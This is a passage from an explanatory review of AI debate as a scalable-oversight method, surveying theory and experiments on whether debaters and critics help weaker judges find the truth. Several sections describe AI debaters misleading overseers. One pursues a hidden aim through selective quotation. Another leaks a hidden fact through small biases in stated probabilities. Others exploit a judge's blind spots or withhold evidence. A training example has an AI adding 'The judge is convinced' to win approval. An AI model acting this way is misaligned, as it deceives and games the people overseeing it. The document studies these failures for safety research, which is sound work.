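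Guan and Hou updated Bob after every batch of debates to reduce his Brier score, the squared difference between his probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. They updated Alice after every fifth batch, rewarding her for exposing Bob's errors and for breaking claims down in ways that led to correct answers.

Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and Alice's average reward was mostly negative. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the larger one took four days to complete 120 updates. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version, Alice's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and Bob's probabilities stayed near 0.5 even though he could see the passage.

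Guan and Hou's results don't establish their conclusion that the failure is structural, a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way language models learn, and not merely a matter of scale. Training barely changed Alice, since the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far she had moved from the original model, stayed almost flat. Her debates therefore can't show where learning would lead. Bob also learned from labelled answers, not from the zero-sum reward in the theory. Guan and Hou also say that their debates were too shallow for serious obfuscation, which they didn't measure.

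The experiment shows that one of the theorem's requirements is hard to meet. Bob has to be good at judging how likely a loosely worded statement about a long passage is to be true, and these models weren't. This should get easier as models improve. Longer passages would probably make it harder, though Guan and Hou didn't vary the length.

### Winning honestly with a hidden aim

A debater can also give the correct answer, say nothing false, and still mislead the judge about something else. Suppose the debater for A in the story about Mara also wants the judge to think badly of the ship's captain. Several passages would show that Mara knew about the fever. The debater quotes one in which the captain keeps the deaths secret, and leaves out a later one in which the captain puts the ship in quarantine. Every quotation is genuine, and the judge correctly picks A. The debater for B could have mentioned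 the quarantine but had no reason to, because defending the captain wouldn't support B.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, write the debater's goal as

$$U = \Phi + \lambda \Psi$$

where Φ is success at the task, such as winning the debate, Ψ is success at the hidden aim, and *λ* is how much the hidden aim matters to the debater. If several strategies win equally often, then any *λ* above zero favours the one that best serves the hidden aim. Rewarding correct verdicts more heavily makes the debater less willing to risk a loss for the sake of that aim. It does nothing to separate strategies that win equally often.

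In their worked example, Ψ measures, in bits, how much the judge's view of the debate leaks about a hidden fact *Q* that is irrelevant to the question. They apply this to the doubly-efficient protocol for varying judgements, in which the probabilities Alice states only have to be close enough to the truth. She can use that margin of error to leak *Q* by stating slightly higher probabilities if *Q* is true and slightly lower ones if it is false. The information leaked in each round grows with the square of the adjustment, and Holland and colleagues show that the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

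Small leaks of information about *Q* add up over many steps. Suppose every step is really a fifty-fifty event and the margin lets Alice say 51% or 49%. Someone who knew her code and counted the outcomes would guess *Q* correctly 51% of the time after one step, about 74% after 1,000 steps, and about 98% after 10,000.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have the cross-examiner look for consistent discrepancies over several rounds, because random errors tend to cancel out over many rounds but a steady bias doesn't. The check gives the judge extra work, and it limits only this one way of leaking information, so others may remain.

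It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary debates, because the analysis assumes a debater that already has a hidden aim and doesn't show that training would produce one. It also measures what the judge could learn from the transcript rather than what the judge comes to believe, so it applies more loosely to the slanted picture of the captain. If such aims do exist, the problem gets worse as models get stronger and inputs get longer. Holland and colleagues find that greater computing resources can widen the range of biases that go unpunished. Longer inputs give the debater more true things to quote and, when they need more rounds, more chances to leak.

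### Steering the judge into a mistake

The protocols so far need a judge who answers the last small question correctly. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warned that a debater might find a "bug" in a human judge, as it might in software, or try bribes or threats. The debater wouldn't need to be able to carry these out, as long as the judge believed them.

According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that a judge has to withstand the worst claims a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards.

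A dishonest debater that searches through more arguments is more likely to find one that fools the judge, even if the judge's error rate stays the same. Suppose a judge makes a mistake on only one claim in 10,000. A debater that can consider 100 ways of putting its case, each ending in a different claim, has about a 1% chance of finding one that fools the judge. A debater that can consider 100,000 will almost certainly find one. The honest debater can explain the mistake, but the judge may not follow the explanation. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates about logic puzzles that their strongest judge got wrong. Eleven of the failures came directly from the judge's own logical errors, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw.

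One proposed remedy is a jury. If seven judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 71% of the time. But if they all make the same mistakes, seven judges are no better than one. If the debater finds a claim that each judge, independently, has only a 40% chance of getting right, a majority of seven is right about 29% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2%. Adding judges helps only if most of them tend to be right about the claim they are judging.

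The proposal focuses on diverse juries because judges with different backgrounds, or AI judges built on different models, are less likely to share a blind spot. The liar then needs a claim that fools most of them. Voudouris and colleagues predict that if most judges share an error, a majority vote will preserve it, however large the panel. They leave open how best to use the judges' confidence, whether judges should deliberate, and whether to mix people with AIs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, deliberation improved accuracy only on diverse panels of AI judges, which is some early support for diverse juries. This result doesn't show whether diversity protects against judge hacking, because the debaters defended assigned statements and couldn't search for claims that the jury would get wrong.

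The opponent may also protect the judge. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes an experiment that kept the judge fixed while the AIs became better at choosing which parts of an image to show it. As the AIs grew stronger, consultancy became less accurate, while debate's accuracy stayed about the same. But debate barely beat a much simpler method, which combined the judge's answers over random selections of the image. The write-up suggests that the opponent helped mostly by making the judge harder to exploit, and that the step-by-step narrowing in the theory contributed little.

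Judge hacking clearly gets worse as debaters get stronger if the judge doesn't improve. Kenton and colleagues (2026) have already seen it in training, where an AI with no opponent added remarks such as "The judge is convinced". As models improve, people may also lose the advantage of knowing things that the models don't. *Confirmation bias* (2026) reanalyses earlier work on scalable oversight and finds that this advantage is probably part of why human evaluators did well. Input length has a weaker effect. A longer document contains more claims on which the debate could end, so a liar has more chances to find one that the judge will get wrong.

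### Yudkowsky and Irving on much stronger systems

If obfuscation and judge hacking both get worse as models become more capable, debate might fail just when models far surpass people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, and Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the original debate proposal, discussed scalable oversight at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. LessWrong user gustaf (2026) wrote up the exchange in *Transcript*. Yudkowsky opened by saying that "superalignment", the problem of aligning systems far beyond human ability, is probably out of reach for "current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement.

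Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions, so a better theorem alone wouldn't refute it. Someone still has to find stable arguments for the questions that matter, train debaters to play the strategies in the proofs, and keep them from exploiting the judge's errors. Guan and Hou's trouble with small models shows how hard it can be to turn a proof into a working system, although a well-funded laboratory could try much harder than they did.

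The best case for Irving's side comes from prover-estimator debate, which he helped design. If its assumptions hold, an obfuscated argument fails even when nobody can find the flaw, and this guarantee still holds when both debaters get stronger. The drawback is that the judge will reject some true answers, though this is safer than accepting false ones. The guarantee also depends on human judgements of the final claims the debate reaches, so it doesn't hold against a debater that can reliably lead people into mistakes.

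Irving doesn't think theory has settled the matter. In his comments on the protocol, he says that experiments since 2018 have been too weak in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments, and he hopes for more trials with people and for datasets built to provoke the problem. He disagrees with Yudkowsky but is still concerned about the pace of AI development. When 80,000 Hours asked him in a separate interview when the right time to slow down would be, he answered "Now" and added that a careful analysis would probably put it some way in the past.

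## Reading experiments in which the judge cannot read the full text

Between 2022 and 2024, most experiments on debate used questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read or could only skim. The first two found that debate made no difference. Later ones found a clear benefit, and one found that accuracy rose as the debaters became more persuasive. The language models in these studies are now several generations old, so their accuracy figures are out of date.

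### A story as a stand-in for expertise

To test whether debate helps people supervise more capable systems, an experimenter needs questions that the judge can't answer alone but someone else can. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) describes a design called sandwiching, in which a non-expert supervises an AI using the method being tested, and the experimenter checks whether the non-expert becomes as accurate as an expert. Such tests are hard to set up repeatedly with real experts, so researchers instead hide a story from the judge and treat anyone who has read it as the expert.

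The stories come from QuALITY, the reading test that Guan and Hou also used. To build it, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) paid 22 writers to read texts averaging about 5,000 tokens, mostly science fiction, and to write ten four-option questions on each. Other people then answered the questions, some with no time limit and others with 45 seconds per question, enough to skim the text or search for a keyword. Pang and colleagues classed a question as hard if most of the hurried readers got it wrong, and about half of the 6,737 questions were hard.

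Careful readers scored 93.5% on the whole test and 89.1% on the hard questions. The best model Pang and colleagues tried scored 55.4% on the whole test. By early 2024, GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% on a selection of hard questions when it could read the story, so models had become good enough to serve as the experts.

Readers judged that 81% of the hard questions needed at least a long paragraph or two of context, but only 26% needed a third of the story or more, so a few well-chosen quotations can supply much of the evidence for most questions. Debate experiments usually keep only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses will be right half the time.

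### Two null results

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to play the debaters. For each question, one writer argued for the correct answer and another for the wrong one, each using at most 500 characters and one to three quotations from the story. Each time a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong.

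The 194 judges could see the entire story, but only for 90 seconds. At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, they could read about 375 words of a 5,000-word story. Some judges saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the arguments as well. Judges who saw quotations could click on one to jump to its place in the text.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) then added a reply. Ten professional writers wrote rebuttals to the existing arguments, with quotations they chose themselves. The sixteen judges were the better-performing half of a trial group. They had up to five minutes per judgement, could consult the story, and could decline to answer.

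| What the judge could use | Correct, one-turn study | Correct, two-turn study |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 63–70% | not tested |
| Story and quotations | 72–74% | 74.8% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 68–72% | 72.2% |

The one-turn column gives ranges because the results varied with how the researchers picked the wrong answer. The two-turn figures are for judges who saw both rounds and had only a mild incentive to abstain. These judges gave wrong answers 20.7% of the time with arguments and 17.5% without. When Parrish and colleagues strongly encouraged abstaining, the rates were 13.3% with arguments and 13.7% without. The arguments had no statistically significant effect on accuracy in the two-turn study.

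After the one-turn study, Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed because the writers worked independently and so didn't expose the weaknesses in each other's arguments. The two-turn study tested that explanation and found no support for it. Mistrust may also have contributed, since 21 of the 91 judges who answered a survey said they had ignored the arguments, some after finding them misleading.

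These null results are narrower than the papers' titles suggest. In both studies, judges who saw no arguments still had the story and the quotations that the two sides had chosen, and in the one-turn study those quotations did help. In later experiments, quotations are part of the debate, and the comparison is with a judge who has no evidence. Parrish and colleagues asked a harder question, whether written arguments help a judge who already has good evidence from both sides.

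### Human debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story. They recruited 19 people to debate and judge, including 12 members of New York University's debate team. On each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotes. After each round, the judge could ask questions and then end the debate or take a small penalty to continue.

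Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. The difference was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). Because some questions were ambiguous, Michael and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%. On average, debates lasted 2.7 rounds and revealed 3.5% of the story, compared with 4.0 rounds and 5.8% for consultancies. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time.

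The comparison between debate and consultancy wasn't fully controlled. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't develop the consultancy protocol until June, and the group of debaters changed in the meantime. Six of the 19 participants were also on the research team.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Human judges were right in 78% of GPT-4's debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition. It was also unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. Judges were right in 87% of the consultancies where it defended the wrong answer, compared with 74% of those where it defended the correct one.

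When skilled humans argued instead of GPT-4, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy. Michael and colleagues take this as early evidence that debate improves and consultancy gets worse as the arguers become more skilled. But they compared only two skill levels, and neither GPT-4 result differed significantly from either human result.

Unlike Parrish and colleagues, Michael and colleagues found a benefit, and they offer three reasons for the difference. Their debates had no fixed length, so a debater always had to expect another reply. Their judges could ask questions. The judges also couldn't skim the story, so they had to rely on the debaters.

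Khan and colleagues' experiments make two of these reasons look less important. Human judges did well even though every debate lasted three rounds, and they were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters or only read a finished transcript. The remaining reason, that judges could not read the story, probably explains much of the difference in debate's measured benefit, because a judge who can look things up has less to gain from debaters.

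Hiding the story from the judge can't explain the difference in accuracy, though, because taking information away shouldn't make a judge better. Parrish and colleagues' two-turn judges were right 72% of the time with the story in front of them, while Khan and colleagues' human judges were right 88% of the time without it. The later judges may have had better arguments, or read them more carefully. They also had clearer questions, since Khan and colleagues kept only those that every careful reader had answered correctly.

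### Language models as debaters

Khan and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debate for three rounds, with both debaters writing at the same time and aiming for about 100 words per turn. The judges were either language models or people. The table shows how often the judges were right.

| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
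| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |

The model judge did barely better than guessing with consultancy, while debate closed roughly 60% of the gap between a judge who knew nothing about the story and one who had read it. Debate's lead over consultancy was also statistically significant with human judges, in a test with 21 judges and 47 questions.

Before this final test, Khan and colleagues ran a series of smaller trials with different prompts, models and word limits. Human accuracy in debates on fixed transcripts stayed between 86% and 92%, and debate beat consultancy in every trial that included both. One trial used the same version of GPT-4 with which Michael and colleagues had found no benefit from debate. Better prompts or chance may explain the different result. Michael and colleagues had only 163 sessions with GPT-4, so a true advantage of ten points would fall just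 inside their margin of error.

### Accuracy and persuasiveness

Khan and colleagues' most important result for scalable oversight concerns what happens as debaters get better at winning. They built 20 debaters of varying skill from four language models. Some debaters used best-of-N, writing *N* drafts of each argument and keeping the one that a scoring model rated most persuasive. The scoring model, GPT-4-Turbo, had no access to the story and compared each draft with a placeholder reply from the opponent. For other debaters, a critic with access to the story suggested improvements, and the debater rewrote its argument.

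Each debater argued both sides of 291 questions against four opponents, and the results determined its persuasiveness rating. Nearly all the debaters were more persuasive when defending the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for higher-rated debaters. Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on a separate set of 400 questions. The higher the debater's rating, the more often the judge was right.

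Choosing drafts only for persuasiveness made the truth easier to find, even though the scoring model had no access to the answer key. This pattern must hold if debate is to keep working as debaters improve. Khan and colleagues' explanation is that optimising for the judge's approval improves a debater's case for the correct answer more than its case for the wrong one.

In consultancy, by contrast, accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive, and those arguing for the wrong answer improved more than those arguing for the right one. Khan and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback had already made the models good at defending correct answers and bad at defending wrong ones, and that choosing among many drafts then gave dishonest consultants more room to discover deceptive approaches.

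That reason should apply to a dishonest debater as well, so the opponent must account for the difference between debate and consultancy. A consultant can leave out a passage without anyone else quoting it, but a dishonest debater with 16 drafts to choose from faces an honest debater who also has 16 and can quote whatever was left out.

Part of the fall in consultancy is a matter of arithmetic, however. Let *c* be the probability that the judge believes a consultant who is right, and *i* the probability that the judge believes one who is wrong. Then

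$$\text{consultant's win rate} = \frac{c+i}{2}, \qquad \text{judge accuracy} = \frac{1+c-i}{2}$$

If consultants win 90% of the time, *i* must be at least 0.8, and accuracy can't exceed 60%. If they always win, accuracy is exactly 50%. Debate has no such limit, because one side's win is the other side's loss. The limit mattered in practice because, as Michael points out, Khan and colleagues' AI judge sided with the consultant about 90% of the time. A more sceptical judge would have made consultancy look better. Michael also reports that accuracy in debate still rose with debater strength in a later study that used a better-calibrated judge and trained the debaters.

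Several details limit how far we can extrapolate the upward trend in debate. The choice of language model affected persuasiveness more than best-of-N did, so the trend partly reflects differences between a few models from 2023. GPT-4-Turbo did not become more skilled when it went from 16 drafts to 32. The link between skill and accuracy was also weaker when the scoring model differed from the judge. All the models had training that encourages honesty, and Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method would suit deceptive models.

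The trend partly held with human judges. Khan and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts, rated 141, and two weaker debaters, a version of Claude 2.1 rated 79 and a version of GPT-3.5 rated −60. People judged the weaker models' debates less accurately than GPT-4-Turbo's, but they were about equally accurate with both weaker models, despite the 139-point difference in rating. The ratings came from AI judges, and people evidently find different things persuasive.

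### What verified quotes contribute

Khan and colleagues read all 161 cases in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In 67% of the debates they judged wrongly, the honest debater had used poor quotations, often leaving out a line from the story that clearly proved the correct answer or disproved a claim by the other side. In 26%, the honest debater hadn't responded properly to the opponent. In 74% of the consultancies they judged wrongly, the judge couldn't get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

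Michael and colleagues found a similar split among human debaters. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest side had made poor use of the evidence. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, there was evidence the judge couldn't get from the consultant. More skill should help an honest debater find the right quotation and a dishonest consultant hide it. This fits the opposite accuracy trends in debate and consultancy, but those trends may not continue, because dishonest debaters will also get better at choosing quotations.

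In another test, Khan and colleagues ran debates in which GPT-4-Turbo could use only quotations, only arguments, or both. The AI judge was least accurate with arguments alone, because the dishonest side could lie more easily, and most accurate with quotations alone. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy because the dishonest side could use the free text to mislead the judge.

This makes the studies look much more consistent. Parrish and colleagues had found that quotations helped people but arguments added nothing. In both studies, most of the benefit came from having two opposing parties search the story for evidence, and little or none came from their arguments about it.

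Verified quotes may also help explain the upward trend. Khan and colleagues' weaker debaters more often invented quotations or copied them inaccurately, while the stronger ones used more and longer verified quotes. Accurate copying should help the honest side most, because the story contains better evidence for the correct answer. If much of the improvement came from more accurate copying, that source of improvement will end once every debater copies accurately, which is easy for current models.

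### A weaker trend across more tasks

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind repeated the comparison on three tasks in which the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. The first used the same 400 QuALITY questions as Khan and colleagues. The second used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. The third used very hard science questions from a test called GPQA, and the hidden text was an expert's explanation of the correct answer.

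The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and four models of varying strength served as judges. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, and all but the weakest also did better with debate than when answering without the text. Every judge did best when it could read the text.

Kenton and colleagues also studied persuasiveness, using five debaters that ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini Pro 1.5 with the best of four drafts. They used the three tasks with hidden texts and others with nothing hidden. More persuasive debaters led to slightly higher judge accuracy. All five debaters had a truth advantage, but there was no clear sign that it grew with persuasiveness. Choosing the best of four drafts made Gemini Pro 1.5 more persuasive without significantly improving the judge's accuracy.

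The mix of tasks explains part of the disagreement with Khan and colleagues. On the tasks with hidden texts, the truth advantage appeared to rise slightly, and accuracy rose too. The trend was unclear mainly on the tasks where nothing was hidden. Kenton and colleagues suggest that differences between debaters matter more when judges can't see the text, because judges then depend more on the debaters. This pattern would also fit the idea that Khan and colleagues' trend came largely from better quoting, which can help only when there is a text to quote.

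Measurement error may account for some of the rest. Kenton and colleagues based their ratings on 512 sampled match-ups, spread over ten pairs of debaters and several tasks. Khan and colleagues had 80 win rates, each based on 291 questions, or more than 23,000 debates on one task. A modest upward trend could easily go undetected in the smaller sample. The ratings also aren't directly comparable, because a 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of debates on Khan and colleagues' scale and 61% on Kenton and colleagues'.

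Kenton and colleagues rated debaters on their opening arguments alone, so nobody could answer a misleading one. Leaving out replies probably didn't hide a strong trend, because replies seem to have contributed little in two studies. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between debates of one and three rounds, and extra rounds didn't help Khan and colleagues' AI judges.

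The two studies also selected drafts differently. Khan and colleagues used up to 32 drafts and scored them by how likely they were to persuade the judge's own model. Kenton and colleagues used four and asked the debater's model to pick the most persuasive. In the main persuasiveness comparison, Gemini Pro 1.5 both picked the drafts and judged the debates, so a mismatch between scorer and judge can't be the explanation there. Weaker selection might be the explanation, though only one of the five debaters used selection.

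On balance, the two studies support a positive trend when debaters can supply evidence that the judge lacks, but the size of the trend is uncertain. Khan and colleagues found a steep trend on QuALITY, but this is poor evidence that it would be equally steep elsewhere.

### When the judge is outreasoned

Hiding a story from the judge withholds information without making the judge less able to understand it. The judge is like a strong chess player who can't see the board while two grandmasters argue about who is winning, and who only needs to know where the pieces are. A beginner looking at the board would also need someone to explain why a quiet move wins ten moves later, and might not follow the explanation. In Khan and colleagues' main experiments with AI judges, the judge was GPT-4-Turbo, the same model as the debaters, so it could understand anything they quoted.

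The hidden-text studies show that a judge can often recover facts from two parties who each have a reason to mislead, that an opponent makes it harder for either party to leave out important evidence, and that the judge may need to see only a few per cent of the source. This is useful for questions about large collections of documents, where part of the supervisor's problem is a lack of time to read.

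These experiments are weaker evidence about a judge who can't follow the reasoning. Software can confirm that a sentence appears in a story, but there is often no comparable check on a step in an argument. Kenton and colleagues doubt that supervisors of very capable systems will have anything as convenient as verified quotes. Khan and colleagues are more hopeful, and suggest that debaters could use simulators in mathematics and experimental data in physics.

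When the text was hidden, Gemma 7B, the weakest judge in Kenton and colleagues' study, did no better after a debate than with neither the text nor a debate, but it did better when it could read the text itself. Judging a debate can evidently be harder than reading the source, and a judge that reasons far less well than the debaters may gain nothing from the debate.

Khan and colleagues also tested debates in which the judge had the same information as the debaters. GPT-4 argued about general-knowledge exam questions before a weaker judge, Claude 2, which did no better than when it answered alone. They suspected that the debates didn't help because Claude 2 had a limited ability to weigh arguments. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that debate helped weaker judges little or not at all on tasks where the judge and debaters had the same information.

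## Experiments in which the judge sees everything but is weaker

People who supervise an AI can usually see what it has produced, but they may lack the skill to tell whether a proof is valid or a program works. Experimenters imitate this by using a weaker model as the judge and giving it everything the debaters have. Kenton and colleagues consider this closer to the long-run problem than hiding a story from the judge, because very capable systems will probably surpass people in mathematics, logic and creativity as well as in knowledge.

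The baseline for debate is also higher in these experiments, because the judge can try to solve the problem alone. The debaters may even persuade the judge to give a wrong answer when it would have answered correctly without them.

### Mathematics, logic and images

Kenton and colleagues (2024) used five text-only tasks in which nothing was hidden from the judge. The tasks were a mix of mathematics and coding, artificial logic puzzles, university-level exam questions, questions chosen to elicit false answers from models, and GPQA science questions without the expert's explanation. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated in front of four judges on 128 questions sampled for each task.

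All in all, judges did better with debate than with consultancy. The comparison with direct answering was much less favourable:

| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | no significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | worse |

Gemini Pro 1.5 judged copies of itself, so its results can't show whether debate helps a judge weaker than the debaters. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the debates. That leaves GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as the informative cases, and their results suggest a small benefit or none. The one significant improvement isn't strong evidence, because if debate made no difference to any of the four judges and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 19% chance of at least one result significant at the 0.05 level.

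A sixth task used university-level questions with images. Debate again beat consultancy and didn't differ significantly from direct answering (*p* = 0.11). But of the four models, only Gemini Pro 1.5 could read images, so it was both debater and judge, and the task didn't test a weaker judge.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges' training is partly to blame. Developers train models to answer questions and choose training methods by how well the models answer them, so judging debates is unfamiliar to them. Training judges on debates might help. Asking the judge to reason step by step before deciding did not help and sometimes lowered accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suggest that weak judges, once they start reasoning for themselves, ignore the debaters' better reasoning.

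### When the AI chooses its side

People don't normally make an AI consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so Kenton and colleagues also studied open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would have chosen itself. In their open debate, one debater does the same and the other has to oppose it. For both, they reused the existing conversations in which the assigned answer matched the model's own choice. That choice was correct 84% of the time on the text-only tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, and 71% on the questions with images.

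In open consultancy, the judge was about as likely to believe the consultant when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, the judge accepted slightly fewer right answers but rejected many more wrong ones. Overall accuracy did not improve. On the tasks with nothing hidden from the judge, accuracy was about the same as in open consultancy for the strongest judge and lower for weaker judges.

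Two judges with similar overall accuracy can affect training differently. In a hypothetical example, an AI is right on 84 questions out of 100. A judge who accepts 90% of its answers, right or wrong, reaches about 77 correct verdicts and approves 14 wrong answers. A more sceptical judge who accepts 82% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones also reaches about 77 correct verdicts, but approves only 8 wrong answers. If the AI is rewarded for approved answers, the second judge reinforces fewer mistakes but also withholds reward from more right answers.

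### A critic that is free to agree

If the second debater is forced to object, it must attack even correct answers. Kenton and colleagues suggested letting both AIs choose what to argue, and the proposer-critic format does this.

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did not meaningfully improve on consultancy for programming problems and abstract puzzles. They used GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano as judge, and Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-4B as judge. In May, Elasky and colleagues reported better results using a critic and mostly stronger models.

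The critic first says whether it agrees with the proposer's solution and why. Both then speak for two rounds, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. The main comparison is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. In another comparison, the judge sees only the problem and the solution, roughly as when a developer uses one model to grade another.

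The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test, where the solver has to infer a rule from examples and produce exactly the right grid. In June, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal on the forum LessWrong, added contest mathematics.

They scored judges by macro-F1. For the verdict "correct", precision is the share of those verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of correct solutions that receive the verdict. F1 combines the two:

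$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of F1 for "correct" and F1 for "incorrect". If a proposer is right 60.8% of the time and the judge accepts every answer, the judge's accuracy is 60.8%. Its macro-F1 is only 0.378, because its F1 is 0.756 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect".

The table gives macro-F1 for each pair, with the debater named before the judge. "One critique" means the judge saw the solution and the critic's opening statement but none of the later speeches.

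| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
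| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate beat consultancy significantly in five of the eight rows: both puzzle pairs, the larger Qwen pair on both of its tasks, and gpt-oss on mathematics. The gpt-oss result is less impressive because the judge did just as well with the solution alone, while consultancy made it worse by leading it to agree with wrong solutions. Full debate is well ahead of showing the judge only the solution in four rows, by about 5 to 19 points.

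The size of the gain also depends on the prompt. When Elasky and colleagues gave the judge in the larger Qwen pair a simpler prompt for the programming problems, consultancy improved and debate's lead fell from 14 points to 7.3. They consider the smaller figure more reliable.

Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the three pairs that gained in the May study, judges were 7.3 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong solution than in consultancy, and about as likely to reject a right one. Opus 4.5 was a partial exception. It was too reluctant to accept good solutions when shown a solution alone, and the largest change in its verdicts was that it accepted more of them. Accepting a wrong solution is the more harmful error in training because it rewards the AI for flawed reasoning.

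### Why some pairs gained and others didn't

The capability gap, measured by how many problems each model solves alone, doesn't explain the pattern. Qwen3.5-35B solves 13.2 percentage points more of the programming problems than its judge, yet debate didn't help. Qwen3.5-122B leads its own judge by only 8.5 points, but debate helped a lot.

Checking a solution was easier for the debaters than finding one, but that alone doesn't explain why three of the five pairs in the May study gained and two didn't. In all five pairs, the debaters solved 60–74% of problems alone but scored 76–91% when they checked solutions.

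Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that did fit the results. One is that the critic has to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. In the pairs that didn't gain, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better.

The other condition is that the judge must check the critique instead of repeating it. Elasky and colleagues used transcripts to count how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves. In the three pairs that gained, judges did this in at least 91% of debates. The gpt-oss judge did it 82% of the time in consultancy but only 31% in debate and 16% with a single critique. The small Qwen judge fell from 67% in consultancy to 53% in debate and 25% with a single critique. Once a critic had spoken, these judges tended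 to summarise what each side said and treat it as testimony.

Both conditions held in three pairs and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether both are necessary. Elasky and colleagues call the condition about the critic a hypothesis that fits their five pairs, and recommend testing whether it holds before relying on debate to reward a model.

There is also reason to doubt that the judges' checking achieves much. The checking rates above are for correct verdicts only, so they don't show how often judges checked when they were misled. In the June post, Elasky and colleagues report that the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of that drop is expected, because critics make their mistakes on harder problems. But the judges in the pairs that gained also scored within three points of their critics, as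 they would if they mostly adopted the critic's verdict. Elasky and colleagues concede that the judges were probably often "just rubber stamping". This does little harm while critics are honest and usually right, but a critic that tried to mislead such a judge would have a good chance of succeeding.

### One critique does most of the work

In the pairs that gained in May, judges who saw only the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94–99% of the time. Later speeches neither helped nor hurt. On the programming problems, adding a second independent consultant didn't close the gap with debate, so debate's benefit doesn't come only from using more computing power. Unlike a second consultant, who only adds more advocacy, a critic may show the judge an input on which the program fails.

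This suggests a procedure that takes little compute, in which one model produces a solution, another criticises it once, and the judge sees both. Elasky and colleagues limit the claim to judging finished answers. If models were trained on the results of debates, the later speeches might still be useful.

The finding doesn't count against the theoretical protocols, which need many rounds because each round narrows the dispute. In these experiments, the debaters argued freely and the disputed solution was short enough for the judge to read in full, so there was little to narrow down. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) studies free-form debate specifically.

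### Objections to the experiment

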